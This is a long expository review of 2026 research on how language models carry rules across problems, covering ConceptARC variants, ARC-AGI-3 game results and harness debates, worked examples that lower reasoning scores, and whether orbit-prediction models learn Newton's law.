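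In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such explanations help predict a model's decisions. They had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, they have gained 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%. By this measure, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, so they carried some information about the model's own criteria. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

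These were judgements about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. A grid rule is easier to check, because a judge can apply it to the examples. Still, it is safer to treat the shares of intended and unintended rules as describing what the models wrote than how they reached their answers.

Another approach uses only the solver's answer, not its explanation. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, started with a correct program for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and a wrong grid from a person or a model. A language model proposed small edits to the program, and the team kept every edited program that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found at least one such program for 49% of the wrong attempts they analysed from people, and for 51% to 63% of those from two open models. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common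 shape red. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that picked the rightmost shape instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

Because the method doesn't require people to explain their answers, it can cover their wrong answers, for which Beger and colleagues had no explanations to judge. It also makes people and models look more alike. Both tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one and often settled on a rule that fitted only some of the examples. A classifier using features of the edited programs could barely distinguish people's errors from those of the models that outscored people.

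Of the errors the method reproduced, only 1.7% of the human ones and 6.7% of those from the stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, matched a program that fitted every example. Both figures are far below o3's 52% on ConceptARC, but the puzzles and models differ. The method also looks only at programs close to the correct one, so it could easily miss a shortcut based on the digits. The rule it finds could have produced the grid but isn't always the one the solver used, and a wrong grid typically had two matching programs.

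### Using one rule in several ways

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five other uses of a rule on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary test but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks.

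Much of that drop comes from requiring five passes, as with the family scores in *Humanity's First Exam*. The team made a fairer comparison on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Trying each of the five uses once found a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. So varying the use exposed some failures that repetition missed, but the difference was only about five percentage points.

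When a model had written a correct program and then failed another test on the same puzzle, its failed answer matched its program's output only 21% of the time. So most of these mistakes came from failing to apply the right rule after writing it down, much as GPT-4 had trouble carrying out the letter-string rules, rather than from following a different rule that also fit the examples. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand. The team didn't give the five tests to people, and mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort.

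### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen its puzzles in training. Ten puzzles per concept is also a small sample. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts from three kinds of parts. A layout sets the scene, a selector picks the objects to change, and an action changes them. A layout might contain a hollow yellow rectangle with small red markers around it. If the selector picks objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the puzzle tests "inside and outside", but if it picks objects above a reference object, the same layout tests "above and below".

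The team generated 100 puzzles for each concept, with three example pairs and ten test grids per puzzle. A reviewer found that 6.2% of the 1,600 puzzles were inconsistent or ambiguous, and the team corrected them. A second review found four more faulty puzzles. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts named the right one for 96.75% of the puzzles.

To keep the results reproducible, Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and so left out the strongest commercial models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B solved the most grids (63.5%), followed by Google's Gemma-4-31B (58.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (45.4%). Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, a share no other language model exceeded.

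The 23.2% is low for a model that has understood the rules, but it is higher than random success would produce. If each of ten tries independently had a 63.5% chance of success, all ten would succeed about 1% of the time (0.635^10), and at least one would succeed almost always. In the actual results, it is more common both for every try to succeed and for every try to fail.

| Share of puzzles with | Independent tries at 63.5% | Qwen3.5-27B | A model that either has the rule or doesn't |
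|---|---|---|---|
| All ten grids right | 1% | 23.2% | 63.5% |
| At least one right | nearly 100% | 93.2% | 63.5% |

Success therefore clusters by puzzle, as expected if the model has worked out some rules and not others. But in 70% of the puzzles the model solved some grids and failed others, which is far from the all-or-nothing pattern in the last column. A partial rule would produce this mix, since it works only on grids that lack the feature it ignores.

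Careless mistakes would have the same effect. A solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in twenty wrong will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, so Qwen may have worked out the rule for well over 23% of the puzzles. The test can't separate the two causes, because the researchers didn't ask the models for their rules.

Faulty puzzles are an unlikely explanation, given the two reviews, but too few examples may be part of the reason. The team trained a small image-based network, using the design from *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, on the new puzzles' example pairs. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids and got all ten right in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4% and got all ten right in 58.3%, more than any of the language models had managed with three. Extra examples rule out competing rules, but they also give a network trained from scratch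 more practice. The language models were not given 24 examples.

### Old puzzles and new ones

Language models averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC and 31.2% on the new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues consider the new puzzles no harder, and suggest that some models saw the old ones in training. This seems to explain only part of the gap, given Qwen3.5-27B's results by concept. The table shows the model's percentage of correct grids for five of the 16 concepts.

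| Concept | Original puzzles | New puzzles | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shape | 78.9 | 77.0 | 2 |
| Center | 97.8 | 83.3 | 15 |
| Inside and outside | 80.0 | 58.0 | 22 |
| Count | 91.1 | 33.3 | 58 |
| Same and different | 95.6 | 36.3 | 59 |

All 160 original puzzles were published together, so leaked answers should raise scores across the concepts, yet the drop on the new puzzles ranges from 2 to 59 points. For "count", the researchers point to a change in the answer format. In the original puzzles, the answer is typically a separate bar whose length gives the count, while in the new ones the solver usually has to draw the bar or stripe over the input grid. Human scores would show whether this makes the puzzles harder, but the researchers relied on their own judgement of difficulty.

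If the new "count" puzzles are no harder for people, the model's 91% on the old ones was a poor measure of how well it understands counting. ConceptARC varies each concept to prevent this problem, but ten puzzles by the same designers may still share patterns that a model can learn.

### Puzzles grouped by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs of the concepts. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The team recorded these numbers just after the third example of each puzzle. They then checked whether a puzzle's numbers were more similar to those of another puzzle with the same label than to those of one with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The table shows how often the same-label puzzle was more similar, both in the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where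 the grouping by operation was strongest and in the small network trained on the puzzles.

| Shared label | Qwen3.5-27B | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, such as recolouring, moving or removing | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Layout mattered most in Qwen's early layers, and grouping by operation took over later. The other three models the team analysed this way showed the same shift. Similar-looking grids don't fully explain the grouping by operation. When the researchers compared only puzzles with the same type of layout and similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%. A comparison using only visual features, without the model, reached 60%.

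The models' internal states reflect more than surface features, but they track how objects change more closely than the concept that determines which objects change. Two recolouring puzzles tend to produce similar internal states, even if one recolours what is inside a box and the other recolours what is above a line. Two puzzles about being inside a box may produce less similar states if one recolours objects and the other deletes them. If a model draws on these similarities, a solved recolouring puzzle should help it more with another recolouring puzzle than a solved "inside" puzzle helps with a different use of "inside".

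There are two reasons for caution about that prediction. The researchers took their measurements before the model had received the test grid or begun its written working, where a reasoning model does much of its problem-solving. The grouping also doesn't track success well. Half of the concepts concern which objects to select, and the other half concern what to do with them. Qwen3.5-27B scored slightly higher on the selection half (66.0% against 60.9%), although its internal states barely grouped puzzles by selection.

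Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and haven't shown that the models use this structure. They propose shifting a model's internal state for one puzzle towards another cluster to see whether the answer changes accordingly. A simpler experiment would put a solved puzzle in the prompt before a new one and compare how much it helps when the two share an operation with how much it helps when they share a concept.

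## ARC-AGI-3: carrying a rule from one game level to the next

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, each with a coloured grid, a few possible moves and no instructions. Unlike a static ARC puzzle, which provides all its examples at the start, a game provides none, so the player has to learn by playing what the moves do and what counts as winning. The levels of a game share rules, which makes a finished level the source problem and the next level the target, as with the rooms in OpenLock. Later levels also add rules, which the OpenLock rooms did not, so a player who carries over every earlier rule still has new ones to discover.

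### How the games work

The foundation describes the design in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a move is one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The games may draw on the same core knowledge as the static puzzles, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go".

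Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that a player pressing keys at random may occasionally win (in the game ls20, the chance is 1 in 355). Later levels are meant to be hard because they combine ideas from earlier ones, not because they are bigger or more obscure.

The designers also tried to stop players from reusing what they learned in a different game. They considered two games too similar if the shortest program that solves both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Any transfer should therefore happen between levels of the same game.

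Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The semi-private and private sets are used as in ARC-AGI-2. The foundation made the public games easier than the hidden ones, with few rules in common, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable.

### How the score works

The ARC-AGI-3 score measures action efficiency, meaning how many moves a player needs to finish a level compared with a human baseline. Thinking, calculating and running code do not count as moves.

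```
level score = (baseline moves ÷ player's moves)², up to 115%
game score  = average of the level scores, with level 1 counted once,
              level 2 counted twice, level 3 three times, and so on
```

If the baseline is 10 moves and the player takes 20, the level score is 25%. With 100 moves it is 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. (As printed, the formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games.)

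Here is a made-up game with five levels, the number in the report's own example.

| Level | Weight | Baseline moves | Player's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The total is 5.34 out of 15, or 35.6%. The player lost six percentage points through a clumsy start and 33 by failing the last level. A cap also limits the game score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 10 out of 15, so high efficiency on some levels can't make up for leaving others unfinished.

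A low move count on a late level suggests that the player carried over the earlier rules, because working them out again would take extra moves. But the scoring doesn't measure how much levels 1 to 3 helped, because it includes no players who start at level 4. Such players would serve the same purpose as the students in Gick and Holyoak's study who were given no story.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time, without instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed all of it, the same threshold it used for ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

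A typical person does much worse than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%. People who never finished a level don't affect its baseline, but they score zero on it, and squaring lowers slow players' scores further.

At launch, the best model on the semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. GPT-5.4 had 0.20%.

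### Winning a level with the wrong rule

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize records every run, so its staff could look for the causes in 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three ways in which the models failed.

The most common failure was to notice what a move did without working out how the game used it. In cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By the fourth move, Opus 4.7 had recorded that one key rotates the container, and by the sixth, that another applies the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero. In cn04, Opus found by move 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it, which was the right idea, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap and followed false signs of progress.

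The second failure was to treat the game as a familiar one. The models often mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong in their written reasoning. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against bricks. It explained cd82 in terms of falling sand and the colour-filling game Flood-It. Each time, the model used moves to test rules that belonged to the other game. Gick and Holyoak's students did something similar with the story of the general's tunnel. The designers had tried to avoid similarities with existing games, so a resemblance was likely to mislead.

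In the third failure, a model won a level without understanding why. The clearest case is Opus 4.7's run on ka59. The game has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between characters. Opus read this layout correctly but assumed that a click teleports the active character. It won level 1 in 37 moves. ARC Prize attributes the win to a misread move that happened to work on a forgiving level. If a click actually switches control to the other character, the active character would seem to jump across the screen, and on a simple level both theories might lead to the same clicks.

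Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus carried over a wrong theory from the first level. The theory became a fixed rule that clicking each target would fill it, and Opus never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, about what a slow win on the first level would earn.

So the model transferred a rule from the source to the target, but the rule was wrong. The teleport theory resembles the unintended rules that models found in ConceptARC, but a player in a game can gather more evidence before relying on a rule. Clicking an empty cell would probably have shown whether clicking teleports anything. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a small open model on these games, similarly notes that finishing a level can leave competing explanations unresolved, and that extra checks use computation and lower the efficiency score.

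However, a check early in the game lowers the score only slightly. If the first of six levels has a baseline of 30 moves, a player who uses ten extra moves for tests loses about two of the game's 100 points, 95 of which come from levels 2 to 6.

ARC Prize puts the game ar25 in the same category, but it fits less well because the rule Opus carried over was correct. Opus recognised by move 4 that the pieces move as mirror images, and it used that rule to win level 1. Level 2 also lets the player move the axis of the mirror. Opus discovered this too late, at move 227, then lost track of it and invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

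The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to settle on one theory early and act on it, even if it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to state the right idea but less likely to commit to it. On ar25 it named the mirror effect, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

These findings depend on how the foundation analyzed the recordings. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game. They then had Codex and Claude Code, coding agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for failures. People checked the findings. The published analysis doesn't count how many runs showed each failure, so "most common" is a judgement. GPT-5.5 also did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the foundation ran it again in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe its interpretations.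 Some of the variety in GPT-5.5's theories may come from that request. As with ConceptARC, the theory a model writes down may not be the one that determines its moves.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how the scores rose during 2026. The Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Month | System | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
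| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's settings | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's settings | 100 |
| December | Tufa Labs | Contest entry, offline | 72.56 |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% score in mid-November. Faisal gives the same figure and the contest score in a report on the foundation's December results.

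Both harnesses send the model the grid as text and take back a move, but they differ in how much of its earlier play the model can still see. The standard harness keeps the grids and the model's visible replies, and its prompt includes the words "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". It discards the private reasoning that came before each reply. It also drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. In a long game, the moves that revealed the rules of level 1 soon disappear, so the model may lose those rules unless it keeps restating them in its replies.

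OpenAI noticed this in July when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. The model was spending a long time on each move because it had to interpret the game afresh every turn. OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's earlier reasoning in the history, and instead of dropping old turns, it used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The 7.8% in the table comes from the semi-private games, so it isn't comparable with these scores.

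The foundation then built a second harness that uses each provider's own way of managing history. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports the model's scores on the semi-private games in both harnesses at each reasoning setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
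| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the provider's harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. The first row, where reasoning is switched off, helps explain why. There is presumably no private reasoning to preserve in that case, so the 61-point gain should come mostly from summarising old turns instead of dropping them. Astra may have done better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little because a model that can't reason privately has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

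In the run at maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even on games they could finish. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because a leading model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

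### What the model loses when the harness forgets

In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the effects of the parts of the provider's harness by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four set-ups, changing one feature at a time. One of the games was cd82, the paint game that Opus 4.7 had failed.

| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Mean score, four games | Score on cd82 |
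|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 | 13.0 |
| Summarised (provider's) | No | Yes | 71.8 | 73.0 |

Summarising old turns and still inviting the model to take notes closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. The model could do without its private reasoning if it had both a summary and its own notes, but did much worse with the summary alone.

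The exact shares are uncertain, as Lencevicius says. Each score comes from a single run, and two runs of the standard set-up on one game scored 58 and 18. The estimated share of the gap due to the earlier reasoning is either 57% or 35%, depending on whether one run is replaced. He also chose games where the gap was already known to be large.

He separately built a simpler test in which a model sees a fact early in an episode and needs it much later, after a harness that keeps only recent turns has dropped it. When the model could look the fact up again, a small OpenAI model succeeded every time, though with extra effort. When it couldn't, it was right 7.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Another company's model showed the same contrast. Inviting the first model to take notes raised its success rate only to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in about a fifth of the episodes,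 and it used the fact in all of those. The model mainly had trouble writing down a fact before knowing that it would matter.

A game rule lies somewhere between these two cases. A player who has forgotten what a key does can use a move to press it again, but can't go back to level 1 to see what winning looked like there.

This would explain why the harness matters more late in a game. In the foundation's published runs on the 25 public games, Gemini 3.8 Flash cleared 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached with the standard harness, and 47 of 50 with the provider's harness. From level 4 onwards, it cleared 15 of 26 and 63 of 75, so the gap grew from 11 percentage points to 26. Lencevicius warns that a run stops at the first level it fails, so these rates largely reflect how far each run got and can't show that the advantage grows with depth.

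### Notes that outlast the level

In the standard harness, Astra retained only the information it repeated. ARC Prize found that it developed a compact notation for this. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a sequence of changes to make, in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note lists the controls and the cells to click, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In the game wa30, a note records the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing.

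Short notes matter because a note survives only if the model copies it into later replies before the old turns disappear. How useful a note is on the next level depends on its content. The player's position and a finished plan are useless once the level ends. The coordinates of a control, like the lever positions in OpenLock, carry over only if the control stays in the same place. Knowing that one control lengthens an arm and another turns it can carry over even if the designers rearrange everything on the screen.

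The foundation drew these examples from recordings and did not test Astra without its notation. The examples show what the model kept track of, but not how much of the 62.7% depended on the notation.

Astra's files in a third harness, PRO-LONG, show more clearly how it built on earlier rules. PRO-LONG lets the model run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through a maze. It then added one program for combat and one for the patrols, as well as a script that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

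Other agents divide their memory more deliberately. Frieder's contest system tests its ideas about a game with short batches of moves, then writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas, and reusable scripts to files. The files remain when the model's context fills up and a new one begins. The agent does not train on the test games, so everything it learns about a game has to be in these files or in the current context. It scored 75.56 in the contest's public standings, running on one graphics card for nine hours.

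Each kind of file addresses a different failure. A file of confirmed rules keeps the source problem available in a form that applies to the next level. A list of rejected ideas could have helped GPT-5.5 on ar25, where it kept returning to games that did not fit the evidence. But the files are only as reliable as the tests behind them. If an agent had recorded "a click teleports the active character" as a confirmed rule after winning level 1 of ka59, the file would have carried the mistake into level 2 and made it seem more certain.

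One safeguard is to write rules that a computer can check. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries to 106. The later version writes its rules as scripts and runs them against the recorded history of the game. If a script predicts a grid that did not occur, the agent knows the rule needs revision, a check that prose notes don't allow. On ka59, a teleport script might have failed on the frames of level 1, before the theory caused any harm.

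It is less clear how much this checking helps. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared versions of one agent with and without these requirements. The version with complete checking came first in all four settings tested, though sometimes by a small margin. But strong models seem to need less enforced checking. At its highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels of the public games without any of these requirements, using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

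Tufa Labs reached a similar view while developing the Duck, an agent that won one of the contest's milestone prizes. According to ARC Prize, the Duck simply drops its oldest messages, and the team reported that hand-built tools lowered its score. Lencevicius adds that the agent carries a structured note from turn to turn, containing its current model of the game's world, goal and actions, along with a list of open questions. Dropping old messages does much less harm when the agent has already written down what it learned from them.

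### Which harness is fair?

The foundation at first wanted no harness on its official leaderboard beyond a minimal shared interface. It argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that a generally intelligent system should not need people to prepare it for a new task, and that a score achieved with a clever harness measures the intelligence of the harness's designers. It also had evidence from harnesses that researchers built while looking at three public games, which the foundation then tested on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it.

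OpenAI objected that no test measures a model in isolation. Discarding the reasoning is itself a choice about the harness, OpenAI argued, and it differs from how the company trains its models and runs them in ChatGPT. François Chollet largely accepted this, according to The Decoder. He would allow general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. Letting each company use its own settings makes the models harder to compare, but he thought that acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly. The Decoder also asks whether the foundation tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the standard harness was not equal for everyone either.

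Since September the foundation has published both scores, which differ by 37 points. Astra needed the two harness settings to reach 99.9%, but they contain no knowledge of the games and did not bring weaker models close to that score. GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially the same settings in July and reached 38.3% on the easier public games, and Gemini 3.8 Flash finished only nine of the 25 public games in the provider's harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in citing the gap as a reason to credit the harness.

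## Science problems of several steps

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player who follows a wrong rule soon sees a screen that differs from what the rule predicts. Someone solving a physics problem in writing gets no such feedback, and can leave out one relation in the second step, do everything else correctly, and finish with a number that looks reasonable.

### Worked examples that lower scores

Testers often put a few solved problems in the prompt, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with school maths. Reasoning models can do worse with these examples than without them, and DeepSeek tests its own reasoning models without any. Scores may drop because the usual examples date from when models were weaker and limit stronger models.

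Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this explanation with better examples. They drew on 114,000 problems with detailed solutions and used DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning as the examples. For each test question, a search program picked the problems with the most similar wording. The team tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, an American school maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Three of the models were Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and two had been trained on R1's solutions.

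Every model was less accurate with examples on both tests, and accuracy fell further with each added example. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. The models that had learned from R1's solutions also lost accuracy, so an unfamiliar style of working doesn't explain the result.

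Wang and colleagues describe two ways the examples fail. In the first, the model mistakes a similar question for the same one and copies steps from it. For instance, one example ranked chemical compounds by how crowded their molecules are. The new question asked for a ranking of benzene compounds, which follow different rules, and the model ranked them by crudely splitting them into two groups. In the second, the example contains the right method, but the model fails to extract or apply it.

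Not all of Wang and colleagues' illustrations are convincing. One question asks about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. In the example, the same digits were split into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. This conclusion is correct, although Wang and colleagues present it as a copied mistake. The two sums must add up to 36 and differ by a multiple of 11, so both must be 18. If the model made a mistake, it was ignoring the other requirement, that the last digit be even.

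The examples were also long, averaging about 6,100 tokens for AIME, and unrelated text of that length might lower scores too. A search by wording can pick a problem with a different structure, like the story of the general's tunnel that misled Gick and Holyoak's students.

### A missing factor of gamma

In one of the physics cases, the example did have the right structure. The question asks how far an unstable particle travels before it decays, and the example solved a problem of this kind in three steps.

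1. Find the particle's lifetime at rest, τ_rest = ħ/Γ. Here Γ is the particle's energy width, which is larger for particles that decay sooner, and ħ is a constant of nature.
2. Allow for time dilation, the slowing of a moving particle's clock. In the laboratory the particle lives for τ_lab = γ × τ_rest, where γ is its total energy divided by its energy at rest.
3. Multiply by the speed to get the distance, d = βc × τ_lab, where c is the speed of light and β is the particle's speed as a fraction of it.

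The model skipped the second step and used the lifetime at rest in the distance formula. The numbers in this table are made up and describe a particle with a width of 0.000658 electronvolts, a rest energy of 5 billion electronvolts and a total energy of 50 billion electronvolts, so γ is 10 and β is 0.995.

| Quantity | All three steps | Without time dilation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime at rest | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² s | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² s |
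| Lifetime in the laboratory | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ s | not calculated |
| Distance | 2.98 mm | 0.298 mm |

The calculated distance is too short by a factor of γ. Testing an extreme case would reveal the mistake, because without γ the distance can never exceed 0.3 mm however energetic the particle is, and physicists know that faster particles travel further before they decay. Checking the units would not reveal it, because γ is a ratio of two energies and has no units.

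A second case involves the chance of seeing a planet pass in front of its star. This chance is proportional to the star's radius divided by the size of the orbit, which depends on the star's mass and the planet's period (the time it takes to complete an orbit). The example contained the law linking period to orbit size, but the model shortened the reasoning to "chance is proportional to one over the period" and answered that one planet was three times as likely to be seen passing as another. The correct ratio is the cube root of 9/2, or about 1.65.

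In these two cases, models failed to use a method they had been given. The cases don't show that the example caused the mistake, since a model that tends to forget time dilation may forget it without any example.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Insight-to-Solve (I2S), in which the model no longer sees the example's solution when it answers the new question. The model first compares the example question with the new one, without solving the new one. It then reads the worked solution and lists the strategies that should carry over. Finally, it solves the new question from that list. A longer version, I2S+, adds rounds in which the model looks for a flaw in its own working and revises it, choosing from checks that include units and extreme cases.

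The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved. In the voting columns, the model answers each question 3 or 32 times with no examples in the prompt, and its most common answer counts as its final answer.

| Model | One direct answer | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
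| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

I2S turned a loss into a gain of four to six points over a direct answer, but a vote of three comes close. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the team ran each model five times, so I2S beat the vote by two to four answers in 150. I2S+ fell slightly behind the vote of 32, though it beat the vote on GPQA for two of the three models. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra attempts at the question rather than from the example. Running the same procedure with an unrelated example would show how much.

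### Orbits without gravity

A model's entire training can also be the source problem. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

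Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given a list of positions, it had to predict the next one, and it did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to the mass of the star times the mass of the planet, divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model had worked out the masses and distances in order to predict the orbits, it should need only a few examples to learn this.

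The model received the true forces for 1% of the observations of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. The team next trained it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One contained the cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. As a control, the team gave the true masses, positions and speeds to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

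The strange formulas are a sign of poor predictions, not evidence that the model calculates cosines. The program could use sines and cosines, and it had to fit some formula to the predictions. Vafa and colleagues say only that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why good prediction isn't enough. Models trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. But when the team trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. It had learned what predicting moves required. That learning still helped with new tasks. After further training, a transformer that had learned to predict moves could say which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that earlier training.

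*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model therefore started with no information about which intervals were close together, and learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out the distances it needed to calculate forces.

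With ordinary numbers as input, a transformer given 100 past positions learned Kepler's description of orbits. Its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions give a planet's place and speed, so the model has to calculate how gravity bends the path. But the ellipse gave better predictions, and training rewarded only accurate predictions.

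The repair has limits. Liu and colleagues used the same central mass in every simulation, whereas the stars in the original experiment differed in mass, and two positions are too few to infer a star's mass. They also looked for the force inside the model but did not test whether the model could use it in a new task.

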